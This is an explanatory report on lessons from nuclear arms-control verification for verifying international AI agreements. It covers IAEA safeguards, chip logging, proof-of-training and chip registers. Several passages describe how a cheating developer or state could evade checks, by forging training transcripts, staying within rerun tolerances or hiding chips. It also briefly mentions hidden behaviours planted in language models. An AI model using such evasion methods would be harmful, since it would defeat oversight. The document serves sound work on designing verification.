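# Verifying International AI Agreements: Lessons from Nuclear Arms Control

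## How nuclear agreements are verified, and how well it has worked

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. Nuclear arms control has more than fifty years of experience with it, and people who want states to agree on limits to powerful AI have used it as a model because they face the same basic problem. A state has little reason to limit its own AI if it thinks a rival can secretly break the same limits. Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that when verification is weak, cheats have less to fear, honest parties start to consider cheating first, and nobody learns of a breach in time to stop it. This assumes that the parties can tell when verification is weak, and that each would rather cheat than be the only one complying. Both assumptions are probably safe where military advantage is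 at stake.

Developers produce a large AI model through a training run, a computation that sets the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). The biggest runs use many thousands of AI chips, specialised data-centre processors, and engineers measure a run's size in FLOPs, the total number of arithmetic operations. Better algorithms and more data also improve AI, but they are hard to track, while chips are physical objects that sit in buildings. Baker therefore treats chips as the most likely counterpart of uranium and plutonium. Obtaining weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb, harder than designing or assembling one, and both metals are rare and radioactive, which makes them unusually easy to track. Chips are a similar bottleneck for large training runs, but they don't emit radiation that would help locate them.

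"Nuclear verification" covers two rather different practices, and Panda and McKeon (2026), who both have a background in nuclear weapons policy, complain in *Trust, but P(verify)* that writers on AI tend to confuse them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, works inside a state to check that its civilian nuclear programme really is civilian. In arms control verification, the states that are parties to a treaty check each other's weapons, or weapons tests, against negotiated limits. An AI inspectorate that visited commercial data centres would resemble the IAEA, while two rival powers checking each other's compliance with a cap on training would be doing arms control. A government's willingness to let the IAEA count fuel rods at a power station is poor evidence that it would let a rival into a missile base.

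### Safeguards on civilian programmes

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise never to make them. They also accept IAEA safeguards, the accounting, inspection and surveillance by which the agency checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors track the material because looking for forbidden machines would not be enough. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for fuel can be rearranged to enrich it for a bomb, and reactors make plutonium as a by-product.

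Verification starts with declarations. A state that has signed a comprehensive safeguards agreement must report every facility that holds nuclear material, apart from mines, mills and some waste sites. It must also supply the floor plans, which inspectors check during construction and again afterwards. Operators keep running accounts of what comes in, what goes out and what is left. Baker notes that these requirements force a cheating state to tell a much more detailed lie, which is easier to expose. For example, Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms. But the shipping papers gave the use as acid filtration, and Syria's atomic energy agency had stopped the deliveries once bombing destroyed a building that the IAEA later judged very likely to have been a secret reactor.

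Inspectors then check the accounts on site every one, three or twelve months, depending on how fast a state could turn the material into a weapon. They also visit at random times. They aim to detect the diversion of a "significant quantity", the IAEA's estimate of the material needed for one bomb (8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium). Critics think a competent designer could build one with half or even an eighth of that. For the most sensitive material, the agency aims for a 90 to 95% chance of detecting a diversion.

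Random sampling makes such a target affordable. Suppose a store holds N cans, the state has tampered with d of them, and inspectors carefully measure n cans chosen at random. The chance that they pick at least one bad can is

1 − C(N − d, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. Take 200 cans of plutonium, with half a kilogram skimmed from each of 16, which adds up to 8 kg. If the instruments never miss a bad can, 26 measurements give a 90% chance of catching the theft, 33 give 95%, and 49 give 99%. The last few points of certainty cost far more than the first ninety, and that is why the agency stops where it does. The same 33 measurements would do badly against a state that had emptied two 4 kg cans and left the rest alone: they would find it about 30% of the time. Inspectors cover that case with quick, crude checks on many cans, such as counting them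 and tipping them to feel the weight, since an empty can is obvious.

Seals and cameras save inspectors from measuring everything again at each visit. After counting material, inspectors seal it in a container that would show any tampering, or leave a camera watching it. If the seal is intact and any footage shows nobody going near the material, the old count still holds. Safeguards specialists call this continuity of knowledge, which is much easier to maintain than to restore once lost.

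When the figures do not add up, the IAEA asks the state to explain, repeats its measurements or requests wider access. If it still cannot verify that the state is complying, it can report the state to the UN Security Council, even without proof of a bomb. Baker finds that in practice the agency reports only cases with fairly plain evidence of a serious violation. Other governments then decide how to respond. The whole verification effort cost about $150 million in 2022, which is not much for a system that covers nearly every country.

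### Limits on weapons

The first strategic arms agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, the SALT I accords of 1972, had no inspections. They froze the building of new launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles and capped missile defences. Each side checked the other only by "national technical means", which were its own satellites, radar and other remote sensors. Moscow had refused inspectors for fear of spying, and satellites made a deal possible without them. The American Corona series alone had returned more than 800,000 photographs by 1972, according to *Nuclear Arms Control & Verification*, a Princeton lecture (Glaser, 2024). The technology came from war planning, but it suited treaty monitoring well because missile silos are large and do not move. In most of their treaties, the two sides also agreed not to obstruct each other's monitoring, for instance by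 hiding things from satellites.

On-site inspections began with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which abolished ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, and continued with the strategic arms treaty START I in 1991. Both treaties relied on an exchange of data in which each side told the other how many missiles of each type it had at each base. Because there was a figure for every base, a single visit could expose a false report. A national total alone would have been nearly impossible to disprove, since the other side would have needed to know about most of the bases. Inspectors visited at short notice, within an annual quota that has ranged from 10 to 28 visits depending on the treaty. They mostly counted items and measured them with simple tools. Glaser puts the totals at about 850 inspections and almost 2,700 missiles destroyed under INF,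 and more than 1,100 inspections under START by 2009.

A missile is easiest to detect as it leaves the factory, so the two countries also monitored each other's factory gates continuously. Up to thirty American monitors lived beside the Soviet plant at Votkinsk, and Soviet monitors did the same at Magna, Utah. The monitors never went inside the plants, but a monitored fence enclosed each site. Anything big enough to be a banned missile had to leave through a designated gate with advance notice, and the monitors there could measure it or, if necessary, X-ray it. START I also let either side require the other to roll out its mobile launchers and open the roofs of their garages so that satellites could count them.

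These treaties mostly limited missiles, submarines and bombers, not the warheads themselves. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) explain in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* that negotiators worried about a surprise first strike, and warheads in storage can't be launched. Limiting missiles, submarines and bombers also made verification far easier, because warheads are small and their designs are secret. New START, the last of these treaties (signed in 2010), went a little further by having inspectors count the actual warheads on deployed missiles. But it dropped the factory monitoring, which had proved expensive and not very useful. Throughout, according to Baker, inspectors went only to declared sites, and each side relied on satellites and spies to find any hidden missiles.

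### Test bans

A nuclear explosion can be detected from far away, so a ban on testing is the easiest of these agreements to check remotely. The partial ban of 1963 covered tests in the air, under water and in space. It relied on national technical means, after the superpowers failed to agree on inspections for underground tests. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would prohibit all nuclear tests. Its organisation has built a network of about 300 stations to detect radioactive particles and shock waves in the ground, the oceans and the air. Analysts locate a blast from the arrival of the waves, much as seismologists locate an earthquake. They trace particles towards their source by running a model of the world's winds backwards.

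The network runs today, although the treaty has never entered into force because several states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. The treaty would let inspectors visit the site of a suspicious event, take samples and drill, but they have no right to do so until it takes effect.

### What the record shows

Baker searched the history of all three families of agreement for serious violations that verification had missed. In each family, the strongest system that states have widely used has had no known major failure. For safeguards, that means agreements with an Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider access to look for undeclared activity. For weapons limits, it means the INF, START I and New START systems, and for testing, the sensor network.

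The result is encouraging, but it rests on very few cases. A system that missed half of all serious violations would still have a one-in-eight chance of catching three out of three. Neither Washington nor Moscow seems to have tried the most serious violation, keeping far more weapons than a treaty allowed. The sensor network's instruments picked up all six of North Korea's known tests, but North Korea announced them, so they don't show whether the network could catch a state trying to muffle an explosion. Baker also offers a more favorable reading, that states may have cheated so little because they expected the other side to notice. Some cheating may remain secret, though he thinks there can't be much, since a country that builds a bomb for deterrence or prestige usually wants others to know, and new governments often reveal what old ones hid.

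The one allegation of serious, secret cheating under the three inspected weapons treaties came 26 years into the INF Treaty, when the United States accused Russia of developing and flight-testing a banned missile. Baker tentatively counts this as a success for American monitoring. But detection only gives a state grounds for a complaint. Each side accused the other, the joint commission set up for such disputes could not settle them, and the agreement collapsed in 2019. Mayhew and colleagues largely blame the failure to make full use of that commission, and argue that positions harden once a compliance dispute becomes public.

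Safeguards without an Additional Protocol have a worse record. Seven states pursued nuclear weapons while they belonged to the NPT as non-nuclear states. As far as anyone knows, none of them tried to take a significant quantity of material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. The accounting at declared sites was good enough that it made more sense to cheat elsewhere. Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities while under comprehensive safeguards agreements, and the IAEA did not detect them in time.

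### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq came closest. The extent of its weapons programme emerged in 1991 only because it had lost the Gulf War. Some of the secret work had gone on next door to buildings that inspectors were visiting, in buildings that routine inspections did not cover. The negotiators who drafted the standard safeguards agreement around 1970 had meant it for known facilities. According to experts Baker cites, they believed that most states could not build a whole fuel cycle by themselves, that intelligence agencies would spot and report any secret plant, and that governments would never accept inspectors who could go anywhere. They also knew of no good method for finding hidden sites. Some of these beliefs were reasonable at the time, but the agreements left little room for change when the beliefs stopped being true.

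The shock led the IAEA to strengthen its inspections, after earlier arguments for doing so had failed. It first began using powers it already had, such as demanding design information earlier and swabbing surfaces for particles of uranium or plutonium. Then in 1997 its board approved the Model Additional Protocol. A state that adopts it must also declare its uranium mines, its centrifuge workshops, its research that uses no nuclear material, and the other buildings on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places with 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to take environmental samples anywhere else in the country, and if the state cannot provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them some other way. But each state decides for itself whether to adopt the protocol.

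Inspectors still need to know where to look. The IAEA has no spies, and Baker finds that its search for hidden plants is less rigorous than its accounting at declared ones. It depends mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies, which have agents and satellites and watch the trade in nuclear equipment. These agencies share tips voluntarily and irregularly, and they provided none in Iraq's case. They need the inspectors too, because other governments have good reason to doubt a rival's secret evidence, which might be wrong or forged, and will more readily believe a laboratory result from an international body. This cooperation worked in Iran, where IAEA inspectors, acting partly on tips, took samples at three suspect sites and found processed uranium at all of them, which Iran struggled to explain. Iran is also the only known case of a state that appeared to be pursuing a weapon while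 applying an Additional Protocol, so the protocol remains almost untried as a means of detecting a secret enrichment plant or reactor.

### The position in late 2026

Two of the three systems have weakened since Baker wrote in 2023. New START expired in February 2026 without a replacement, so no treaty now limits American and Russian strategic forces or lets either country inspect the other's. Russia had already suspended its participation in 2023. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, attributes the failure to extend the treaty largely to the war in Ukraine and American worries about China's nuclear build-up. The inspection methods had not broken down, which fits Panda and McKeon's view that the main obstacles to strong verification have always been political.

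Safeguards still cover most of the world. The IAEA counted 191 states with safeguards agreements in force in mid-2025, 144 of which also had an Additional Protocol. For 2025, the agency concluded that all nuclear material, including any undeclared material, was in peaceful use in 75 states, but it was still evaluating another 63 that had both agreements, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). There was a similar backlog in 2021, when 60 of 132 evaluations were open. An open evaluation is not an accusation, but it means that proving the absence of a secret programme can take years, even when the state cooperates.

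Iran has almost entirely stopped cooperating with the IAEA. It stopped applying its Additional Protocol in February 2021. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement over undeclared material and activities. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined in later that month. The agency withdrew its inspectors. A deal to bring them back lasted from September to November 2025, and the United States and Israel struck Iran again in February 2026. In June 2026, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) listed 22 declared nuclear facilities in Iran, of which inspectors had recently been able to enter only the Bushehr power plant. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reported that this was still the case in November.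 At the board's quarterly meeting that month, four Western governments complained that the agency had lacked continuity of knowledge for a year and a half.

The gap is large by the agency's own measure. Just before the first strikes, it estimated that Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, containing as much as 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. It now cannot say where that material is or how much remains. It also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors had planned to visit the plant on 13 June, the day the bombing started.

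Iran shut the inspectors out of these sites rather than deceiving them, and the inspectors reported it, so this does not strictly count against the record that Baker compiled. But accounts of Iran's nuclear material that took decades to build went out of date within weeks, and remote monitoring has not made up for the lost access. Early in 2026 the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic in commercial satellite images of the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored some of its most highly enriched uranium. The agency asked to go in and check the inventory, and Iran replied that the site had suffered illegal military attacks.

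## Checking a declared training run: Shavit's "What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?"

Nuclear inspectors can weigh plutonium, but they can't tell by looking at a chip whether it spent the last month training a forbidden model or forecasting the weather. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that AI chips should log traces of their work, which inspectors could check on a random sample of chips. Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained in 2022 with about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOPs.

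In Shavit's design, a Prover (a company or government) trains models and wants to show that it follows the rules, and a Verifier checks whether it does. Shavit assumes that the Prover may gain from cheating but will cheat only if it can still appear compliant. Refusing an inspection would therefore count as a sign of guilt, as it does in a financial audit. The assumption does not cover a state that keeps inspectors out, as Iran has done since 2025.

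Shavit leaves open which rules a treaty would set. A Verifier who knows how the Prover trained a model can check the total FLOPs, look for banned material in the data, such as code for cyberattacks, and test the finished model's abilities. It can also check how much of the training used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. A treaty could combine these checks, for example by banning any model that had more than a set amount of reinforcement learning on coding and scores above a set threshold on a hacking test. Or it could only require states to report their large runs. The design doesn't cover small runs on consumer hardware or copies of a finished model. Because copies can spread undetectably, the Verifier has to catch a forbidden model while the Prover is training it or soon after.

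### From a chip's memory to a training record

A large model's weights do not fit on one chip, so developers split them across many, and each chip updates its own piece at every step of training. Shavit would have the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, pause the chip at random moments and save a copy of that piece, called a weight snapshot, to the Prover's storage. The timing is random because a Prover that knew it could swap in fake weights just before each snapshot.

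The firmware also computes a hash of the snapshot. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string. The same file always gives the same string, and it is impractical to find a different file that gives that string too. The Verifier can therefore hold the hash without learning the weights, and can later check whether a snapshot the Prover hands over is the real one. The chip keeps the hash in memory that only the firmware can write to, or sends it to a server that the Verifier trusts.

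A snapshot alone is millions or billions of unlabelled numbers, but it is the nearly unique product of particular data and settings. The Prover must therefore keep a training transcript, a record of how the snapshot was produced. It contains the training data in order, the settings, and full copies of the weights ("checkpoints") saved during training. The Prover must give the Verifier hashes of all this even for small runs, because nobody can tell from one piece of the weights how big the run was.

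Repeating a whole training run to check its transcript would take as much compute as the original, so the Verifier picks only a few segments to check. A trusted cluster, a small set of chips that both sides trust, reruns these segments with no outside connection and no permanent storage. The Prover loads the real files, and the cluster confirms that they match the hashes. For each segment, it then repeats the training from one checkpoint on the recorded data and checks whether the result is close to the next checkpoint. The cluster reports only a pass or a fail, so the Verifier never sees the data or the weights. It can also run the agreed tests on the finished model.

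"Close to" is a weak point because tiny differences in hardware make even honest repetitions of a run diverge. *OVIG* (2026), a newer scheme in which a committee replays parts of a run, has the same problem. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) adds that a rerun whose hash differs from the original's therefore proves nothing. The Verifier has to allow some tolerance, and a cheat can try to keep any deviations within it.

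The Prover also has possession of the chips, and Shavit accepts that a skilled attacker with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's security features. But most such attacks leave damage that is very hard to hide, so inspectors would look for tampering, read the logs and check each chip's serial number. A Prover that does not want foreigners in its data centres could send the sampled chips to a neutral site. The sample is useful only if the Verifier also has a complete register of who owns which chips.

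### How many chips to inspect

The arithmetic resembles the sampling of plutonium cans. The number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period is

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H/(aTC))(1 − e^(−f·Tm)))] · (Tm/T)

where

- s is the number of chips sampled per period;
- p is the desired probability of catching the run;
- H is the size of the run in FLOPs;
- a is the number of FLOPs one chip can do in a day;
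- C is the number of chips the Prover owns;
- T is the length of the run in days;
- Tm is the length of the monitoring period in days;
- f is the average number of snapshots a chip saves per day.

The run needs H/(aT) chips, so a randomly chosen chip took part with probability H/(aTC). The factor 1 − e^(−f·Tm) is the chance that the chip saved at least one snapshot during a monitoring period. Multiplying the two gives q, the chance that one sampled chip exposes the Prover. The Verifier draws s·T/Tm chips over the whole run, and the chance that none of them exposes the Prover is (1 − q)^(s·T/Tm). Requiring this to be at most 1 − p and solving for s gives the formula.

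Shavit's example is a scaled-up Chinchilla training run of just under 10^25 FLOPs, hidden among 10 million chips. He treats the whole world as one Prover because several companies, perhaps on a government's orders, might each contribute a few chips. Each chip performs 3 × 10^15 FLOPs per second and saves a snapshot every ten days on average (f = 0.1). The run and the monitoring period both last 30 days, and the Verifier wants a 90% chance of catching the run. The run needs about 1,300 chips, or one in every 7,900. About 95% of those will hold a snapshot from the run, so inspectors must sample about 19,000 chips a month, or 232,000 a year. If each inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, this requires 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

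The rate of 1,000 a year is Shavit's guess. It means sampling about four chips every working day and checking each for tampering. Catching the original Chinchilla would be far harder, requiring about 1.3 million samples a year among 10 million H100s (data-centre chips that Nvidia released in 2022).

When q is small, the length of the run cancels out. With Shavit's values for p, f and Tm, the number of samples a year is roughly 880 × aC/H, where aC is the amount of computation all the world's chips can do in a day. More or faster chips raise the number of samples, and bigger runs lower it.

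All of these have changed since 2023. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) that the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025, twice the stock in Shavit's example. But Epoch AI puts their combined computing power at only about 20 million H100s, so the average chip was no faster than an H100. Shavit had allowed for chips three times as fast, so total capacity was about two-thirds of what he assumed. Training runs have grown much more than the chip stock. The largest that Epoch AI lists, xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOPs. Putting these figures into the formula gives the following.

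| Case | World stock of chips | H (FLOPs) | Samples a year | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit's example | 10 million at 3 × 10^15 FLOPs a second | about 10^25 | 232,000 | 232 |
| Late 2025 | 20 million at 10^15 | 10^25 | 153,000 | 153 |
| Late 2025, 8-bit training | 20 million at 1.98 × 10^15 | 10^25 | 302,000 | 302 |
| After another year's growth | 2.6 times the late-2025 capacity | 10^25 | 400,000 | 400 |
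| Late 2025, a run the size of Grok 4 | 20 million at 10^15 | 5 × 10^26 | 3,000 | 3 |

The third row allows for training with less precise, 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates the H100 at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, about double its 16-bit speed, so a cheater would need only about half as many chips. The fourth row uses the growth in computing capacity reported in Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. None of these numbers is precise. Most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two, which makes the count of inspectors similarly uncertain.

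On current trends, the job gets easier for a Verifier who cares only about the frontier. If the largest runs keep growing about fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates they have since 2020, while computing capacity grows 2.6-fold, the work of catching one roughly halves every year. But the work of policing a fixed limit of 10^25 FLOPs grows 2.6-fold a year. Better algorithms add to that work, since a state that wants to keep a particular ability from a rival has to keep lowering the limit.

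Snapshots from the first H FLOPs can't prove a violation, because the Prover could have stopped at the limit. The 90% guarantee therefore covers only runs that reach at least 2H. To catch a run of 10^25 FLOPs, the Verifier must set H at half that, which doubles all the numbers. Even so, six inspectors is very few for a run the size of Grok 4.

A Prover gains little by trading the number of chips against the length of the run. Using more chips for less time raises the chance of detection, and Shavit finds that using fewer chips for longer lowers it by less than 5%, even if the run takes a hundred times as long. Few developers would want to prolong a run anyway. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months are no longer worthwhile.

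### Forged transcripts

A convincing fake transcript would defeat the scheme, however many chips the inspectors sampled. A Prover could attempt a crude fake by falsely claiming that the snapshot shows the model's random starting weights, or by reporting one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. Shavit would prevent both by requiring every run to start from weights that a public random-number generator produces from a short seed. Detecting fake transcripts in general is much harder, and Shavit defines that problem without solving it.

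Shavit starts from *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2021), which proposed a way for a model's owner to prove that it had done the training. A thief who has stolen only the final weights lacks the intermediate checkpoints, and inventing a plausible set should take at least as much work as training the model honestly. Other researchers soon found ways to fake the checkpoints with much less work. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), fully fixing this depends on a better mathematical understanding of training.

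Shavit's version, Proof-of-Training-Transcript, must withstand a more capable cheater. The Prover already has the true transcript and can alter it, and may be willing to spend more than the original training cost, perhaps double, to hide a forbidden run. A protocol succeeds if it nearly always accepts honest transcripts, costs little to run, and makes it prohibitively slow to forge a transcript that would pass. Nobody has proved that any method does this for large models. Shavit does see an advantage for the Verifier in that the Prover must commit to a transcript without knowing which tests will follow. The Verifier can therefore keep some tests secret, as the IAEA does.

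*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) offered a first partial answer, which covers the data but not all the settings. Its first tool ties the order of the data to its content. The Prover hashes every item in the dataset, then hashes the results together with a small number it chooses. This produces the seed that sets the starting weights and the order in which the data is used. If the Prover later changes a single bit of the declared data, the order changes completely and no longer fits the checkpoints.

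The second tool relies on the fact that a model briefly does better on examples it has just trained on than on similar ones it has not seen. For each checkpoint, the Verifier compares the model's error on a sample of the latest training data with its error on data held back from training. Invented checkpoints don't show the expected advantage on the latest data. In tests on GPT-2, a small language model, this comparison detected fake checkpoints made by blending two real ones, transcripts that joined two separate runs, and cases where the Prover had skipped some of the declared data. The new checks used about 1.3% as much compute as the original training.

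These tests cannot detect extra, undeclared data, because the Verifier does not know which examples to test. Rerunning a segment of training reveals additions as small as 5%, but only if the Verifier picks the right segment. Choi and colleagues admit that a modest addition in a few places would go undetected. A small change to the weights that plants a hidden behaviour might also go undetected. Their main test model had 124 million weights and trained on 8.8 billion tokens (fragments of text). By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, that is less than a ten-millionth of the computation used to train Grok 4. The memorisation effect became clearer in larger models, up to a billion weights, which is encouraging.

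Work since then has made checking quicker and less demanding, mostly for customers who suspect a supplier. *PoLO* (2025) embeds a chain of watermarks in the model as it trains, and checking them takes 1.5 to 10% of the effort of training. Forging them takes only 1.1 to 4 times as much effort as honest training, which might deter commercial fraud but probably wouldn't stop a government determined to get a forbidden model. *PoTS* (2025) has an auditor check steps during training and sets the tolerance from the auditor's own repeated runs. It was designed to catch hidden behaviours that a trainer plants in a language model, but earlier detection would help a treaty too.

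*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) breaks the work into smaller pieces. The supplier records hashes at the boundaries between blocks of a model's layers, and the customer picks some blocks and steps to rerun inside a sealed-off part of a processor. This relies on the security of that hardware, which is risky when the Prover is a state whose own chip engineers might compromise it. In April 2026, *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* found that neither statistical checks of reruns nor secure hardware of this kind yet existed at the scale of the largest runs.

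### Unlogged chips and unpredictable data

AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no simple way for firmware to identify which job is running. Until someone finds one, he would exempt some chips from logging. The guarantee would then cover only the chips that the Prover agrees to have monitored, which leaves a large gap. Measurements of electric current may help to close it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) cites a classifier that separated training from other work with 97% accuracy.

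Older chips are a second weakness. In 2023 Shavit worried about the hundreds of thousands of chips already sold, many without the necessary security features, but expected them to matter less over time. The stock has since grown to many millions, and the logging firmware is still a proposal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes on-chip logging as moderately feasible, one to five years away, and worth attempting even on existing chips. Waiting for unmonitored chips to become obsolete would be slow. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it.

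Reinforcement learning poses a different problem. The model produces much of its own training data by attempting tasks, so the Prover cannot hash that data before the run starts. Choi and colleagues' protocol can handle data that arrives in large batches by computing a new seed for each batch, but they state that it does not apply to reinforcement learning. This was a minor issue in 2023, but it matters much more now that developers devote more of their effort to training after the initial stage of learning from text.

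### Is training still the right thing to monitor?

Shavit's design assumes that the most dangerous models will keep needing the largest training runs, and he acknowledged that researchers disagreed sharply about this. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a good example of why some doubt it. Epoch AI estimates that its final training run used less computation than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5. A limit set just above GPT-5's run would therefore have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

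Epoch AI attributed this to commercial pressure, since scaling up the later stages of training would have taken OpenAI more time. It expected the company to return to larger runs with GPT-6. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* likewise argued that the race to scale up the initial stage was not over, despite the disappointment with GPT-4.5. Even if both are right, a FLOP limit would still be a loose measure of ability. The estimates also leave out experiments, and GPT-5 probably took more computation than GPT-4.5 once those are included. A treaty that counted only final runs would give developers a reason to move work into experiments.

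Training runs that were once at the frontier have also become routine. The largest data centre of late 2025 could do more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's (OpenAI's 2023 model) every month (Lee, 2025, *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). Epoch AI projects that over 200 notable models will exceed 10^26 FLOPs by 2030. A fixed limit would therefore give the Verifier ever more transcripts to check, which is the part of the design that nobody has yet made secure.

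A limit on training also does not restrict inference, the running of finished models. Li estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, much faster than computing capacity. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI uses its fleet, equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, both for research and to serve about a billion users. Chips declared for inference could secretly be used for some training. Shavit thought inference would be fairly easy to add to his design, because the weights are in the chip's memory and a snapshot of that memory could be matched to a declared model. That would show which models a state was running, but a treaty would need separate rules on how much the state could use them.

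Shavit's scheme covers a training run split among several data centres as long as each uses monitored chips, and the formula does not depend on where the chips are. An illegal run spread over data centres in five countries leaves as many snapshots as one in a single building, but inspectors will find them only if their sample includes chips in those countries. The scheme does not cover consumer chips. Shavit expected large runs on them to be possible but slow and expensive, because they exchange data slowly. If such runs became practical, a Verifier would have to look for the buildings or the networking equipment instead.

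## Accounting for all the chips and finding hidden data centres

Under Shavit's scheme, inspectors choose their sample from a register of chips. If a state leaves a data centre's chips off the register, inspectors will never sample them, and the state can train whatever it likes there. Iraq exploited the same kind of gap in nuclear safeguards. Baker worked out how nuclear accounting could be adapted to close the gap for chips. He meant to show that methods with a track record could work, not to propose a policy.

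### A register of chips

Under Baker's scheme, each state would give an international organisation the location, technical specification and unique identifier of every advanced AI chip on its territory and every machine that makes them. States could keep data-centre chips only in factories, warehouses, data centres and recycling plants, or briefly in transit between them. A large stock of chips anywhere else would be a violation, even if inspectors could not prove how the chips had been used. Nearly all of the scheme's checks have precedents in nuclear arms control.

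| Check on chips | What it should catch | Nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips with unique identifiers | False or inconsistent reports | Accounts of nuclear material; serial numbers on missiles and fuel assemblies |
| Instruments on chip-making machines, and monitors at factory exits | Secret production at known factories | Unattended item counters in nuclear plants; the monitors at Votkinsk and Magna |
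| Tracking what factories buy | Undeclared chip-making machines | Intelligence agencies' monitoring of the nuclear trade |
| Random checks that listed chips are present | Chips moved out of declared sites | Random checks of nuclear material and missiles |
| Verification of building layouts | Secret rooms | The IAEA's checks of floor plans during and after construction |
| Supervised destruction | Chips reported as scrapped but kept | Inspections of missile destruction |

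In a random check, inspectors pick identifiers from the register and the operator has to produce those chips. An operator who had sold a chip could claim to have just shipped it elsewhere, so Baker proposes requiring each site to keep its chips for a minimum period after they arrive. Inspectors would also watch the exits during a visit, in case someone moved chips out of a room before it was inspected. Old chips could go into monitored storage until they were obsolete, which would make it less important to watch their destruction.

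Baker counts at least five layers of defence against a large hidden stock of chips, and tentatively considers the system highly reliable. He bases that judgement on how well the nuclear versions of these layers have worked, since nobody has tried the chip versions. The system works best for chips that inspectors have tracked since they left the factory.

### Stocks, smuggling and satellites

New chips should be easier to track than uranium. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and a handful of factories, mostly owned by Taiwan's TSMC, produce nearly all of those chips. Uranium mines and processing plants are much more scattered. But stray particles can reveal an enrichment plant, and Baker found no equivalent for chips. About 20 million AI chips are also already in use, and no international inspector tracked them from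 the factory.

Smuggling gives some idea of how many chips could go missing. The United States has restricted exports of its best AI chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an article from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites an estimate that smugglers still got more than 450,000 of these chips into China in 2024 and 2025. That is about 2% of the world's stock. If they were all as fast as H100s, an organisation that gathered them all could use them to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about two weeks at full speed.

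The smugglers were evading American export controls, though, and may not have had to hide from the Chinese government. If China signed a treaty and meant to keep it, its own police would be looking for unregistered chips. Owners of smuggled chips would still have a reason not to register them, and a government that wanted to cheat could draw on chips that the manufacturers had lost track of.

Very large data centres are hard to hide from above. A training run the size of Grok 4's, done in 30 days, would need about 190,000 H100s at full speed. Each draws up to 700 watts, so the chips alone would use about 135 megawatts, nearly all of which ends up as heat. Baker notes that analysts looking for enrichment plants can find heat in infrared satellite images, or look for roofs where snow does not settle. Epoch AI already uses satellite images of cooling equipment to help estimate the capacity of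 the largest AI data centres. But companies have announced most of those sites, so this is weak evidence that analysts could find one that a government is trying to hide.

Smaller sites are harder to find. About 3,900 H100s could complete a run of 10^25 FLOPs in 30 days, and they would draw less than 3 megawatts before cooling, which would not stand out on an industrial estate. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellites as a supplement to other methods, because a state could put its chips underground, under water or in a disguised building. It could also split them among many small sites. But hiding chips is risky. For example, few companies know how to build an underwater data centre, and any of their employees might talk.

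*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also favours tracking chips over searching for hidden data centres, because the chip supply chain is narrow and better methods of distributed training will let many data centres act as one.

### Checking a chip's location remotely

A chip can also help prove where it is. A server in a known place sends it a message and times the reply. Signals travel about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 km away. Using several servers can narrow this down to a general area without revealing the exact address. The chip signs its replies with a secret key, but anyone with a copy of the key could reply from somewhere else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* identifies theft of the key as the main security problem.

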